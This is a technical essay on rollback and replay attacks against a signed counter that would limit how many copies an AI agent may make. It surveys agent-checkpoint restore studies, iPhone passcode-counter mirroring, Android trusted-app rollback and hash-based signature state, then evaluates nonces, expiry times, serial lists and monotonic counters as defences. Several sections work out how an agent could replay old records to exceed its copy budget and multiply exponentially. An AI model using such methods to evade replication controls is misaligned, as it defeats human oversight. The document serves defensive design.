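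The security of one-shot signatures was in doubt for several years. The 2020 paper included a proof in an idealised setting, where everyone can query certain programs but nobody can look inside them. According to Shmueli and Zhandry, another researcher found an error in the proof in 2023, and the 2020 team retracted it. The error did not lead to an attack, but it left open whether one-shot signatures could exist. Shmueli and Zhandry argue that the original techniques probably cannot repair the proof, so they designed a new scheme and proved it secure in the idealised setting without further assumptions. Outside that setting, their proof relies on a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes two programs with the same behaviour impossible to tell apart in practice, and on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors.

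Storing the keys is a major obstacle, because quantum states decay quickly and a signing key has to last until the agent needs it. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (Huang and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) estimates that the number of qubits in the new scheme's signing key grows roughly as *λ*⁴, where *λ* is the security parameter, and reduces this to roughly *λ*². *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) reaches roughly *λ* in the idealised setting, the slowest growth possible. The two teams have since merged their results in *Uncloneable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Huang, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026), which still describes long-term quantum memory as one of the most challenging resources for quantum computers.

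Muraleedharan and colleagues calculated the hardware that a simplified version would need. Signing a single bit with *λ* = 10 takes 2,438 logical qubits, which are error-corrected qubits each built from many physical ones. Generating the key takes about 678 million elementary operations. These figures exclude obfuscation, which the scheme needs to be secure and which they consider largely impractical at present. Their simplification also lets an attacker who can choose the inputs to key generation produce two copies of the same signing key and sign two messages. They outline a possible repair but have not yet specified it fully or proved it secure.

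## Where has restoring old but authentic state defeated a limit in practice?

Researchers have defeated limits on AI agents, iPhones and Android phones by restoring genuine old data. In each attack, the old data passed a check because the check used no record of what had happened since. A US standard for digital signatures restricts backups to prevent a similar failure. None of this work involved a replication counter.

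### Agents restored from a checkpoint

Many agent frameworks, the software that turns an AI model into an agent, save checkpoints as the agent works. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the agent's state, such as its conversation and current step. If the agent crashes or goes wrong, the framework or an operator can restore a checkpoint and let the agent try again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the agent has done something irreversible after the checkpoint was saved.

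In their main example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank transfers the money. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent tries to pay again. The bank refuses a second request with the same reference number, but the restored agent makes up a different one, and Bob ends up with $1,000. Preventing the second payment would require a record, kept outside the checkpoint, that the agent had already completed this task.

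Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the model Qwen3-32B and connected to simulated services. The agent duplicated the action in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 trials without one. The experiment was small and used only one model, but restoring the checkpoint clearly caused the duplication.

A second experiment is closer to a counter record. An employee asks an agent to delete a customer's data, and a manager authorises the deletion with a signed, single-use token. After the deletion, the employee restores the agent to its state just after it received the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. The agent again holds the token and has no memory of using it. When the approval service checked only the signature, it accepted the old token in both trials. When the service also kept a list of used tokens, it rejected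 every reuse. Two trials is a small sample, but a signature check always gives the same result for the same token, so the only uncertainty was whether the agent would present it. Naming the customer in the token would have prevented this misuse, but not a repeat of the same action, which a copy limit has to prevent.

In one of the two experiments, the attacker is an outsider who can crash the agent and rely on the framework to restore it. In the other, the attacker is an insider who can use the rewind feature. The agent is not the attacker in either case.

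Similar faults occur in software already in use. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or stale actions, including resent emails and repeated charges, in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. They also cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. If someone uses a single-use token to take a snapshot of Vault's database, the token reappears when an operator restores the snapshot. The restore rolls back the server's own records, so a list of used tokens protects against replay only if nobody restores an old version of the list.

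Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, also called ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the request is the same in substance, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without repeating the action. If it differs, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. If the request would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent beforehand. Zheng and colleagues have not implemented it, and they caution that the second model could misclassify a request or be fooled. A gate for copies would probably need only the log, because it could count every request to run a copy, however the agent worded it.

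### Attacks that leave the checkpoints unaltered

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines more broadly what can go wrong when checkpoints work as designed. It assumes an attacker who can influence the agent's instructions or a tool's replies, and can cause a failure that leads someone to restore the agent, but who cannot alter a checkpoint, tamper with the recovery software or forge an approval.

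In their model, a restored agent is a mixture of old and new. The parts that the checkpoint covers return to their earlier state, other parts of the agent may keep their current state, and the outside world does not go back at all. This combination may never have existed in an uninterrupted run. Wu and colleagues exploited such combinations in Hermes, a general-purpose agent, Cline, a coding agent, and LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows:

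| System | What went back | What stayed current | What the system still accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | The project files, to a version with malware | The agent's record that the cleaned files had passed a security check | The earlier pass | The agent released the malware as verified |
| Cline | The task history, to a pending change to a test mailbox | The mail service's selected mailbox, by then the real one | The user's authorisation | The agent set up forwarding on the real mailbox |
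| LangGraph | The workflow, to just after the user approved a payment | The payment already made | The user's approval | The agent paid twice |

The LangGraph attack most resembles replay of a copy budget, because one approval should permit one payment, just as "1 left" should permit one copy. The approval was genuine, but the restored workflow had no record of the first payment, and the second request had no identifier linking it to the first. The Hermes attack shows that a restore can also cause harm by pairing old files with a newer security result, because Hermes had no record of which version of the files had passed the check.

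Wu and colleagues measured how common such failures are by running 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems: these three, the framework CrewAI, and E2B, which takes snapshots of an entire virtual machine. In each of the 1,735 runs, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint. The checkpoint had left out part of the agent's internal state that mattered for the task in 67.2% of runs, and the restored agent produced a different outcome that mattered in 67.7%. The failure most relevant to a copy budget is an external action whose effect persists while the agent's record of it disappears. This occurred in only 40 runs (2.3%), which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to the benchmark, because few of its tasks had lasting effects on outside services. Starting a copy on a provider's machine does have such an effect, so the 2.3% figure is weak evidence of how often a restored agent would make uncounted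 copies.

A separate test used 96 workflows that had lasting effects, such as payments and messages. The researchers caused a failure between the external action and the step that records it, then restored the agent. When the workflow acted before recording, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 cases, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent skipped an action it had never performed. Both errors are serious for payments. For a copy limit, recording first is safer because the worst result is that the agent loses a copy it was entitled to make, whereas acting first can produce an uncounted copy.

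Wu and colleagues recommend mechanisms that involve the outside service, such as transactions that complete both the action and its record or neither, request identifiers that stay the same across retries, and durable records of external effects. They found no general mechanism of this kind in the systems they reviewed.

Neither study tested a counter record, but some of these recovery features would restore one automatically. Cline snapshots every file in the agent's workspace after each file change or terminal command and by default keeps the snapshots indefinitely. A user can restore the files without restoring the task history. If the counter record were one of those files, an operator who only wanted to undo a bad edit would also restore the agent's old allowance.

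### The passcode counter on an iPhone

An iPhone calculates its encryption keys from the user's passcode and a secret number built into its processor, so an attacker has to try passcodes on the phone itself. The iPhone 5c makes the user wait after five wrong attempts, at first for about 5 seconds and eventually for an hour. The owner can also set it to erase its data after ten wrong attempts.

In 2016, the FBI wanted to unlock a terrorism suspect's iPhone 5c. Outside experts suggested copying the phone's flash memory and restoring the copy after each set of guesses. *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) showed that this worked, using parts that cost less than $100, although the FBI's director had said it would not. The phone kept its count of wrong attempts in the flash memory, so restoring an earlier copy also restored the earlier count. The phone accepted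 the restored memory, which contained its own genuine data, and allowed six more guesses before imposing a one-minute wait. A count of past attempts stored outside the flash chip could have exposed the restore.

A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, so trying them all at six guesses per restore takes at most 1,667 restores. Skorobogatov calculated that this would take about 40 hours, at about 90 seconds per restore. Preparing several copies of the memory in advance cuts this to about 20 hours. A six-digit passcode would take about three months. He showed that the counter resets but did not run a full search.

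He suggested longer passcodes and stronger authentication between the phone and its memory. Longer passcodes make unlimited guessing slower, but they do not restore the limit on guesses. Authentication can stop an outsider from reading or writing the memory, but it does not show that the data is current.

Apple's later devices store the count elsewhere. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a security subsystem with its own storage, separate from the main flash memory. In devices first released since autumn 2020, a dedicated chip holds "counter lockboxes", each of which contains a counter, a maximum number of attempts and data for checking the passcode. When somebody enters a passcode, the chip does the following:

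1. It adds one to the counter.
2. If the counter now exceeds the maximum, it erases the lockbox, and the protected data becomes unreadable.
3. Otherwise, it checks the passcode. If the passcode is correct, it releases a secret that the phone needs to decrypt the user's data, and resets the counter to 0.

Restoring the main flash memory no longer restores the count. The chip counts each attempt before checking the passcode, so an attacker cannot avoid the count by cutting the power after a wrong guess. The attacker cannot simply bypass the counter, because the same chip holds a secret needed for decryption. A gate that releases the keys to a model's weights could combine counting and access in the same way.

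This is Apple's description of its own design, not an independent test. Apple also acknowledges that older models with a Secure Enclave used a simpler memory chip, which had no counter lockboxes and relied mainly on its physical connection to prevent outside access.

### Old signed programs on Android phones

Trusted applications run inside an Android phone's TEE and handle tasks such as checking PINs and fingerprints. The manufacturer signs each one, and the phone verifies the signature before loading it. When a manufacturer fixes a security flaw, it signs a new version, but the signature on the flawed version remains valid. An attacker who controls the phone's main operating system can put the old version back and exploit the flaw.

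The standard protection is a version number in the signed part of the program. The phone records in protected storage the highest version number it has accepted and rejects any program with a lower one. But the manufacturer has to raise the number when it fixes a flaw, because the phone accepts both versions if they have the same number.

*Spill the TeA*, by Busch, Mao and Payer, examined how manufacturers used rollback protection. The study collected 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 software releases for 51 phone models by five manufacturers, and used 37 publicly known flaws to identify 2,582 vulnerable ones. Phones running the latest software could still load 265 of these, and 29 of the 51 models were affected. The study found only 190 increases in a version number, and only 22 of them blocked a known vulnerable application. Those 22 came an average of 99 days after the flaw became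 public.

The researchers also tried loading old applications on four fully updated phones. Every application they expected to load did, and on two phones they used the old flaws to take control of a trusted application. One phone rejected an old version of an application whose version number the manufacturer had since raised. So raising the number worked when manufacturers did it, but of the five manufacturers only Samsung did, at first irregularly and then routinely on its newer models. One TEE system in the study had no version field.

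Some phones still accepted applications that the manufacturer had removed from its software updates, because an attacker could supply the file from an older release. Removing an application changed only what the manufacturer itself distributed. Similarly, a rule to delete old counter records affects only agents that obey it.

The count of 265 is probably too low, because Busch and colleagues could include only publicly known flaws. But they tested loading on just four models, and other phones might have protections that the version numbers do not show, although the researchers found little sign of any.

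### Signing keys that must never go back

Some signature schemes fail if the signer itself returns to an earlier state. NIST, the US standards institute, sets out rules for two such schemes in *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (SP 800-208; Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020). Both should withstand attacks by quantum computers, and they suit devices that will check software updates for decades.

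In these schemes, a private key is a large collection of one-time keys, and the signer must use each for only one message. Each signature reveals part of its one-time key. Signatures on two different messages with the same one-time key may reveal enough for an attacker to forge signatures on other messages. The signer therefore records which keys it has used, usually with a simple counter.

Suppose the signer makes a backup when the counter is at 500, signs 100 more messages and then restores the backup after a crash. The next 100 signatures will reuse the one-time keys from those messages. Each new signature still verifies on its own, since a verifier does not normally keep a record of the keys the signer has used. *Hash-based Signatures* (Wiggers, 2026), a draft guide for internet standards, says that a verifier with access to all past signatures could detect the reuse, because each signature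 includes the number of its one-time key.

Cooper and colleagues require the signer to create keys and signatures inside a hardware module that never exports secret key material, even in encrypted form, because the signer could restore an encrypted backup and reuse its keys. The draft by Wiggers says a signer must irrevocably update its counter before releasing a signature. It recommends dedicated hardware because a counter that resists rollback is difficult to build in software alone.

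Under the export ban, an owner loses a key if the only hardware module that holds it breaks. This is a serious problem because some of these keys have to last 10 to 20 years or more. One workaround is to create several keys at the start and have devices accept signatures from any of them. Companies objected to the ban, and Moody (2024) announced in *Update on SP 800-208* that NIST would revise the rules to permit export while limiting its danger. NIST's project page *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures HBS*, last updated in April 2025, describes the revision as still in progress.

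The NIST rules are a precaution and do not document a real incident. They show that the designers considered accidental rollback likely enough to rule out ordinary backups, even for signers with every reason to follow the rules.

### How well do these cases match a replication counter?

The single-use token in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues is the closest match to a signed counter record. A service issued the token, the agent carried it, and it worked again after a restore when the service checked only the signature. But an employee rewound the agent, which had no memory of using the token. An agent could deliberately replay a saved record without being rewound, but neither Zheng and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested whether agents would do so.

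Of these cases, the iPhone attack has the arithmetic closest to replaying a signed counter. With six guesses per restore, *n* restores give 6(*n* + 1) guesses, just as *n* replays of "3 left" give 3(*n* + 1) copies. But an attacker who has the phone also has the counter and the lock, which is why Apple needed special hardware. A gate for agents can run on a computer that the agent does not control, so it could keep the count in an ordinary database as long as nobody restores an old version.

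The agent is harder to limit than the phone in another respect, because copies of it can run on many machines and replay their inherited records at the same time. Skorobogatov could prepare several copies of the phone's flash memory, but he could use only one at a time because the passcode check needs the secret in that phone's processor.

The Android study matches the signature check closely, since the phones accepted genuine old signatures when the stored version number had not increased. It is a weaker guide to how often a replication limit would fail, because manufacturers had to decide to raise the version number and most did not, while a replication gate could lower the remaining count automatically with every approval. Restoring an old counter record also gives an attacker a larger allowance, rather than the known flaw that an old trusted application provides.

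The rules for hash-based signatures are more relevant to the issuer than to the agent. Returning to an old state harms a signer, so training, careful procedures and suitable hardware can help it avoid this. A gate cannot rely on a replicating agent to cooperate in the same way, because the agent may gain from an old record. But an issuer or gate that keeps the true count has the same problem with backups as a signer. If it restores last week's database after a crash, every agent can again make the number of copies it has made since that backup, even if no agent has replayed anything.

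## What do nonces and expiry times add?

Nonces and expiry times are the usual defences against replay on computer networks. Both work well against someone who records another party's message and resends it. They are weaker against an agent that holds an old counter record and the key it needs to answer questions about itself. How much they help depends on who signs the nonce and what the gate stores.

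### Challenge and response

A gate uses a nonce in a procedure called challenge and response:

1. The agent asks the gate to approve a copy.
2. The gate picks a random nonce *N*, stores it and sends it to the agent.
3. The agent signs *N* with its private key and returns the signature.
4. The gate checks the signature with the agent's public key, and checks that the signed nonce is the one it stored.
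5. The gate deletes *N*, so that it cannot accept the same answer twice.

Nobody could have prepared the answer before step 2, because nobody knew *N*. If the gate sends *N* at 12:00:00 and the answer arrives at 12:00:02, the signature is at most two seconds old. The gate measures this with its own clock, so the agent's clock doesn't matter.

A timestamp chosen by the signer is a poor substitute for a nonce chosen by the server. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a bank employee who uses a bank computer to sign a batch of future-dated requests. The employee then copies them to a machine that never held the key and uses them later. An unpredictable nonce from the server prevents this.

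A random nonce could repeat, and an agent that had saved its answer from the first time could then reuse it. Among *n* random nonces of *b* bits, the probability that any two are equal is about *n*²/2^(*b*+1) when this value is small. For 2^40 nonces of 128 bits, this gives 2^80/2^129 = 2^−49, or about 1 in 560 trillion. A gate that sent a million nonces a day would take about 3,000 years to send 2^40 nonces.

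### The agent signs the nonce with its record

The gate can ask the agent to sign the nonce together with its counter record. The answer then contains the issuer's signature on the record, which may be months old, and a signature the agent made seconds earlier on the nonce and the record. An agent whose latest record reads "0 left" can answer with a saved "3 left" record, and both signatures will verify.

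The agent's signed reply to a nonce shows that somebody with its key is answering now, and which record they are presenting. This stops an outsider who recorded an earlier exchange from replaying it, but it doesn't stop the agent, or a copy that inherited the record and the key, from presenting an old record. In the logic of Burrows, Abadi and Needham, the nonce makes the agent's statement fresh but not the issuer's, and the gate has no reason to treat the agent as an authority on its own copy count.

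The same gap exists in remote attestation, where a device sends signed evidence about its own hardware and software. According to the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a matching nonce shows that the device signed its evidence after the checking party generated the nonce, but the values in the evidence may be much older. For example, a device might measure itself at startup and save the result until it has a network connection and receives a nonce.

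The IETF makes the signer responsible for ensuring values are still current when it signs. A checking party that trusts the device can also ask it how old a value is and add the time since it sent the nonce. Neither measure works against a replicating agent that wants to make more copies, because the agent signs its own record and can understate the record's age.

### An outside store signs the nonce with the current value

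The gate can instead send the nonce to an outside store, meaning memory that holds the latest counter value and that the agent cannot restore to an earlier state:

1. The gate sends the store the agent's identifier and a new nonce *N*.
2. The store looks up the agent's current count, say 0, and signs the identifier, the count and *N* together.
3. The gate checks the signature, the identifier and the nonce, and bases its decision on the signed count.

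The gate can now confirm that the count was current at some moment after it chose *N*, but only if the store looks up the count after receiving the nonce. A store that answered from a saved copy would have the same fault as the device with its startup measurements.

The agent could even carry the messages between the gate and the store. If the agent delayed or withheld an answer, the gate would refuse the copy. The agent could not substitute an earlier answer, because that would contain the wrong nonce. The gate no longer needs the agent's own record to decide. If the gate reads the count directly from its own database, it doesn't need a nonce either, because nobody can then replay an old answer.

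A correct answer can still go out of date immediately. The IETF notes that a device's state may change just after it signs its evidence, so a nonce can limit how old the evidence is but can't guarantee that it is still accurate. A copy count changes with every approval, so the store should lower the count in the same step as it answers.

### The gate remembers which records it has accepted

Single-use serial numbers don't require a nonce or a separate store. The issuer gives each record its own serial, and the gate keeps a list of the serials it has accepted. Suppose the agent presents a "3 left" record with serial 501 for the first time. The gate approves a copy and adds 501 to its list, and the issuer signs "2 left" with serial 502. If the agent later presents a saved duplicate of "3 left", the gate finds 501 on the list and refuses. Zheng and colleagues' approval service used this method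 and rejected every reused deletion token.

A serial shows whether the gate has accepted a record before, but not whether the record is the latest. Suppose the issuer replaces an agent's unused "3 left" record with "0 left". The old record's serial, 501, is not on the gate's list of accepted serials, so the agent can still present that record and make all three copies. To withdraw an unused record, the issuer has to get the gate to add its serial to the list.

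If the gate marks serial 501 as spent and its reply is then lost in a network failure, the agent has neither its copy nor its "2 left" record. The gate can store the reply with the spent serial and resend it when the agent retries, without approving a second copy.

The list takes little space. If the gate accepts a million records a day and stores 16 bytes for each for seven days, it needs 1,000,000 × 16 × 7 = 112,000,000 bytes, or 112 MB, plus whatever the database adds for searching. Seven days is enough only if every record expires within that time. If records never expired, the gate would have to keep every serial forever, but the list would still grow by only about 5.8 GB a year.

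Sharing the list is harder than storing it. Suppose two gates keep separate lists, and the issuer signs a new record after every approval without keeping a tally. The agent can present "3 left" once at each gate, which gives it two copies and two "2 left" records. Presenting each of those at both gates gives it four more copies and four "1 left" records, and presenting those at both gates gives it another eight copies. The total is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 copies from a budget of three. Fett and colleagues consider a strict single-use check very strong protection for web servers, but not always feasible when several servers at one address have no shared memory.

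### When somebody restores the memory itself

Each arrangement relies on something that the gate or the store remembers, and an operator may restore that memory from a backup too.

| Arrangement | Who must remember what | What happens after a restore |
|---|---|---|
| The agent signs the nonce | The gate: the open nonce, until the answer arrives | The gate may accept a saved answer to a nonce that was open at the time of the backup |
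| An outside store signs the nonce | The gate: the open nonce. The store: the latest count for each agent, for as long as the limit applies | The store signs an old count with a new nonce, and the gate accepts it |
| Single-use serials | The gate: each spent serial, until the record expires | Records that agents spent after the backup work again |

If the gate's open nonces are restored from a backup, the gate can simply discard them and send new ones. It should also reseed its random number generator with fresh randomness, because a backup of a whole virtual machine can include the generator's state, and the gate might then send the same nonces as before. An agent that had saved the store's answers to those nonces could replay them.

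A nonce doesn't protect against a store that has been restored to an earlier state, because the store signs the old count with a new nonce. Even agents that kept no old records then get extra copies. If a list of serials is restored instead, an agent benefits only if it saved a spent record. An agent that followed the rules holds only its latest record, which still has the right number.

To recover from a restored list, the gate can refuse every record that the issuer signed before the restore. Each agent then needs a replacement, and the issuer can provide the right one only if it has its own log of what it has signed. If records expire after seven days, the gate can lift this rule seven days after the restore, because all the affected records will have expired.

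### How many copies fit into one hour?

An issuer can also put an expiry time into the signed record. The gate refuses the record once its clock passes that time, without storing any nonces or serials. This shortens the period in which an old record can be replayed, but the record still works until it expires.

Suppose the issuer signs "3 left" at 12:00 and the record expires at 13:00. The agent saves a duplicate of the record and can present it once every ten minutes, because each copy of the agent takes that long to start. From 12:00 to 12:50 it presents "3 left" six times and makes six copies, three more than its budget. If every copy inherits the record and the key and does the same, the number of agents doubles every ten minutes. After six rounds there are 2^6 = 64 agents, of which 63 are copies.

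| Time between presentations | Copies if only the first agent replays | Copies if every agent replays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 (3 extra) | 63 (60 extra) |
| 5 minutes | 12 (9 extra) | 4,095 (4,092 extra) |
| 2 minutes | 30 (27 extra) | about 1.07 billion |

A lack of servers or money, rather than the expiry time, would stop the agents long before they reached a billion. To rule out replay completely, the validity period would have to be shorter than the time between two presentations. Over a network, that could be less than a second, and honest agents with slow connections would then fail too.

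The replay can also continue past 13:00 if every new record is valid for a full hour. The single agent's last use of "3 left", at 12:50, gives it a "2 left" record that expires at 13:50, which it can present five times from 13:00 to 13:40. The last of these gives it a "1 left" record that expires at 14:40, which it can also present five times. The total is then 16 copies, 13 more than the budget. The issuer can prevent this extension by giving each new record the same expiry time as the record it replaces.

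An honest agent that has not used its allowance by 13:00 will need a renewal. If the issuer renews whatever record it receives, a dishonest agent can submit its saved "3 left" record shortly before each expiry and keep it valid indefinitely. The issuer therefore has to store the latest count and check it before each renewal. Expiry times do not remove the need for a stored count, and shorter validity periods mean the issuer has to check it more often.

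### Whose clock?

Like the timestamps that Denning and Sacco proposed, an expiry time depends on a trustworthy clock. A gate on its own server can use ordinary network time. Getting a trustworthy time is harder when the gate is a program on the agent's machine, such as one inside a TEE that releases the keys to the model's weights. The IETF notes that many TEEs can read only an untrusted clock outside the protected area. Someone who controls the operating system could set that clock back to 12:30 whenever the agent wants to use its record. The program could send a nonce to a time server, which would sign it along with the current time, but the program would then need an outside party for every decision.

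Clocks also disagree slightly, so programs that check expiry times usually allow a margin. Authlib's *JSON Web Token*, the documentation for a software library that handles signed tokens, gives the usual margin as no more than a few minutes. With a five-minute margin, the record that expires at 13:00 works until 13:05, and the agent that presents it every ten minutes gets a seventh copy.

The IETF also describes a method that needs only one trusted clock. A central distributor sends everyone a new identifier at regular intervals, and signers include the most recent one in what they sign. The gate only has to store a few recent identifiers, however many agents there are. This suits information that changes slowly, but a copy count can change several times before the next identifier arrives, and until then a replaced record still passes. An attacker who can delay the identifiers reaching the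 gate can also make old evidence look current.

### What current agent credentials promise

Many web services accept JSON Web Tokens, which are small signed packages of statements about a user or program. A token can contain its time of issue and a unique identifier called `jti`. Authlib describes the identifier as a way to prevent replay, but the identifier does this only if the receiver keeps a list of those it has already seen, as with the serials above.

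DPoP, the standard by Fett and colleagues, protects against the use of stolen access tokens in OAuth, a widely used framework for giving programs limited access to web services. The server that issues the token ties it to the client's public key. With each request, the client sends the token and a newly signed proof, which contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier (`jti`) and a hash of the token. A thief who has only the token cannot produce the proof. The receiving server accepts each proof for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes, and can store each `jti` for that long to refuse a second use. It can also require a nonce, but clients may reuse the same nonce until the server sends a new one, so the nonce alone does not make a proof single-use.

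If the token were a counter record, DPoP would work much like having the agent sign the gate's nonce. The hash would show which record the agent was presenting, but the agent could sign a new proof for an old record as easily as for its latest one. DPoP does not claim to prevent this. Fett and colleagues state that a valid proof alone is not enough to decide whether to grant access.

Nonces are also starting to be used in issuing certificates. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an applicant to obtain a nonce, so that the attestation evidence in its certificate request is fresh. As with attestation in general, the nonce shows that the signature is recent but does not show that every value in the evidence is.

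Two proposals, both drafts by individuals and not standards, deal specifically with software agents. *SAIP* (Jovancevic, 2026) proposes a signed header that identifies the agent behind each request and leaves decisions about permission to other mechanisms. Servers must reject a request whose timestamp differs from their own clock by more than 300 seconds, but remembering nonces is only recommended. A server that does not remember them will accept an exact duplicate of a request until the timestamp is too old, because the duplicate has the same nonce, time, method and address. The draft therefore goes too far in calling replay "structurally impossible" in one of its modes on the grounds that the signature covers those four values for a single request.

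Another part of Jovancevic's draft could detect some restored agents. The client and the server each keep a sequence number, which must never decrease. An agent restored in full from a backup would return with an old number, and the server would reject it. But an agent that restored only its old counter record would still have the current sequence number, so the server would not detect the rollback.

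The draft *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) comes closer to replication because it covers agents that start other agents. The parent asks a central Registry for a certificate for its child. It generates a timestamp and a random 128-bit nonce and includes both in the request. The Registry refuses the request if the timestamp is more than 60 seconds from its own clock in either direction, or if it has received the nonce before. It must store each nonce for at least two minutes, because a request dated 60 seconds ahead remains acceptable for 120 seconds. A nonce counts as used even if the Registry refuses the request. Otherwise, somebody could keep resending a refused request until circumstances changed and the Registry accepted it.

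Because the parent chooses the nonce, these rules stop others from resending its request but do not stop the parent from making a new one. A restored parent would generate another nonce, as the restored agent in Zheng and colleagues' payment experiment made up another reference number. The Registry limits children by keeping a count, which it checks and updates in one step. This count caps how many children exist at the same time, so it is not a copy budget, but a Registry could keep a copy budget in the same way.

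Trujillo requires a refusal if the Registry is unreachable. That rule would not help if an operator had restored the Registry from an old backup, because the Registry would still be reachable and would return an old count.

Trujillo directly addresses outdated state in the signed policies that set what an agent may do, using version numbers similar to those on Android's trusted applications. The checking party must refuse a new policy unless its number is higher than that of the policy in force. The signatures have to cover the number, or an attacker could raise it on an old policy and present that policy as new. This protection also fails if the checking party reverts to an earlier state and forgets the latest number.

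## How does a monotonic counter expose an old state?

A hardware monotonic counter can protect the latest version number from rollback, because software can raise the number but cannot lower it, even if someone restores an old backup to the disk. The counter could therefore supply the input the agent cannot change back, which the restoration argument requires.

Most research on such counters concerns programs inside TEEs. The designs below come from that field, and their inventors tested them on password checkers, databases, car electronics and software deployment, not on replicating agents.

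### What a TEE has to leave outside

An enclave is a program that Intel's SGX protects. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (Cen and Zhang) places the enclave's boundary at the processor package, so the protection should hold even against malware that fully controls the operating system. A gate can use attestation to check which program an enclave is running, so the gate could rely on a small counting program on the agent's machine, even if the agent controls the rest of that machine.

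The enclave's memory does not survive a restart, so the program has to keep its sealed state on an ordinary disk, where someone can replace the file with an older copy.

*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes rollback from ordinary replay. In a replay, an attacker sends an old message to a recipient whose memory is up to date, whereas in a rollback the recipient itself returns to an earlier state and has nothing newer to compare the message with.

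The counting program needs a number that survives a restart and the disk's owner cannot set back. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip whose specification requires at least four monotonic counters. Some flash storage contains a replay-protected memory block (RPMB), a region with its own secure counter. According to *CRISP* (2024), a paper on protecting cloud storage, the eMMC standard for flash chips introduced the RPMB in version 4.4. Intel also used to offer counters to SGX enclaves through a separate service.

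### Matching the file to the hardware

Suppose the hardware counter reads *c*. To save a new state, the program does two things:

- It writes the state and the number *c* + 1 to disk, sealed together so that nobody can change either.
- It raises the hardware counter to *c* + 1.

When the program loads a file, it checks the seal, reads the hardware counter and accepts the file only if the two numbers match. For an agent with three copies left, this could look as follows:

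| Event | State in the file | Number in the file | Hardware counter | Decision on loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent receives its allowance | 3 left | 7 | 7 | accept |
| The agent makes one copy | 2 left | 8 | 8 | accept |
| The agent puts the old file back | 3 left | 7 | 8 | refuse |

The program rejects the old file, even though its seal is still valid, because the hardware counter is now at 8 and no command can return it to 7.

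The hardware counter numbers the versions of the file, so it goes up as the allowance goes down. If the issuer later renews the allowance to "5 left", the renewed file becomes version 9.

One counter value can protect any amount of data. Burke and colleagues explain that systems of this kind hash each item, combine the hashes into a single digest, and sign the digest together with the counter value. If the digest covers the counter record, a log and a set of keys, the agent cannot restore an old copy of one and leave the others current.

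### Who compares the two numbers?

The comparison is an ordinary line of code, so an agent that controls the program can delete it and load "3 left" even though the hardware counter still reads 8. The counter limits an agent only if someone else does the comparison.

The comparison could run inside a TEE, in a program that also holds something every copy needs, such as the key to the model's weights. The agent could start an edited version without the comparison, but that version could not open the sealed file because the sealing key depends on the program's identity.

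An older genuine version of the program is more dangerous because, like the old trusted applications on Android phones, it may contain a flaw that lets the agent skip the check. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) describes Keyfort, a toolkit for TEEs on processors with the open RISC-V design. Keyfort prevents older versions from running by extending the security monitor, the trusted firmware that starts and isolates enclaves. The monitor records the latest version of each program and starts only that version. A newer version has to go through a separate update procedure.

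The other possibility is for a remote gate to compare the numbers. As with an outside store, it needs a reading signed together with its nonce, so that the agent cannot present an old one. The exchange could run like this:

1. The agent presents "3 left", which the issuer signed together with the counter's identifier and the number 7.
2. The gate sends a nonce. The hardware signs the nonce, the counter's identifier and the current reading.
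3. The gate checks the signature, the nonce and the identifier, and continues only if the reading is 7.
4. The issuer signs "2 left" with the number 8, and the agent raises the counter.
5. The gate sends a second nonce and lets the copy run only after it receives a signed reading of 8.

Without step 5, the agent could take its copy and leave the counter at 7, and "3 left" would pass again the next time.

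The identifier matters because software can usually create several counters. If the record didn't name its counter, the agent could create a second one, raise it to 7 and always present that one. Deleting the original and creating a replacement would also work, unless the hardware never reuses an identifier. Intel's service gave every counter a cryptographically unique identifier.

A remote gate may have to rely on the program in the TEE to do the comparison. Cen and Zhang describe evidence that an enclave can forward to a remote server, but it covers the security of the counter service and the underlying hardware, not a counter's value. Keyfort adds the program's identifier, version and permitted number of instances to the attestation report, but it doesn't add a counter value either. A gate that used either system would check that the right program was running and then trust its result.

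### A crash between the two steps

Saving the file and raising the counter are separate operations, and a machine can crash between them. Suppose the agent has "3 left" in a file numbered 7 and is about to make a copy.

If the program raises the counter first and then crashes before saving the new file, the hardware counter reads 8 but the newest file on disk is number 7. The program will reject file 7, and there is no file 8. Parno and colleagues point out that the counter will now always be ahead of anything on the disk, so the program can never continue. A power cut at that moment would therefore make an honest agent lose its whole allowance.

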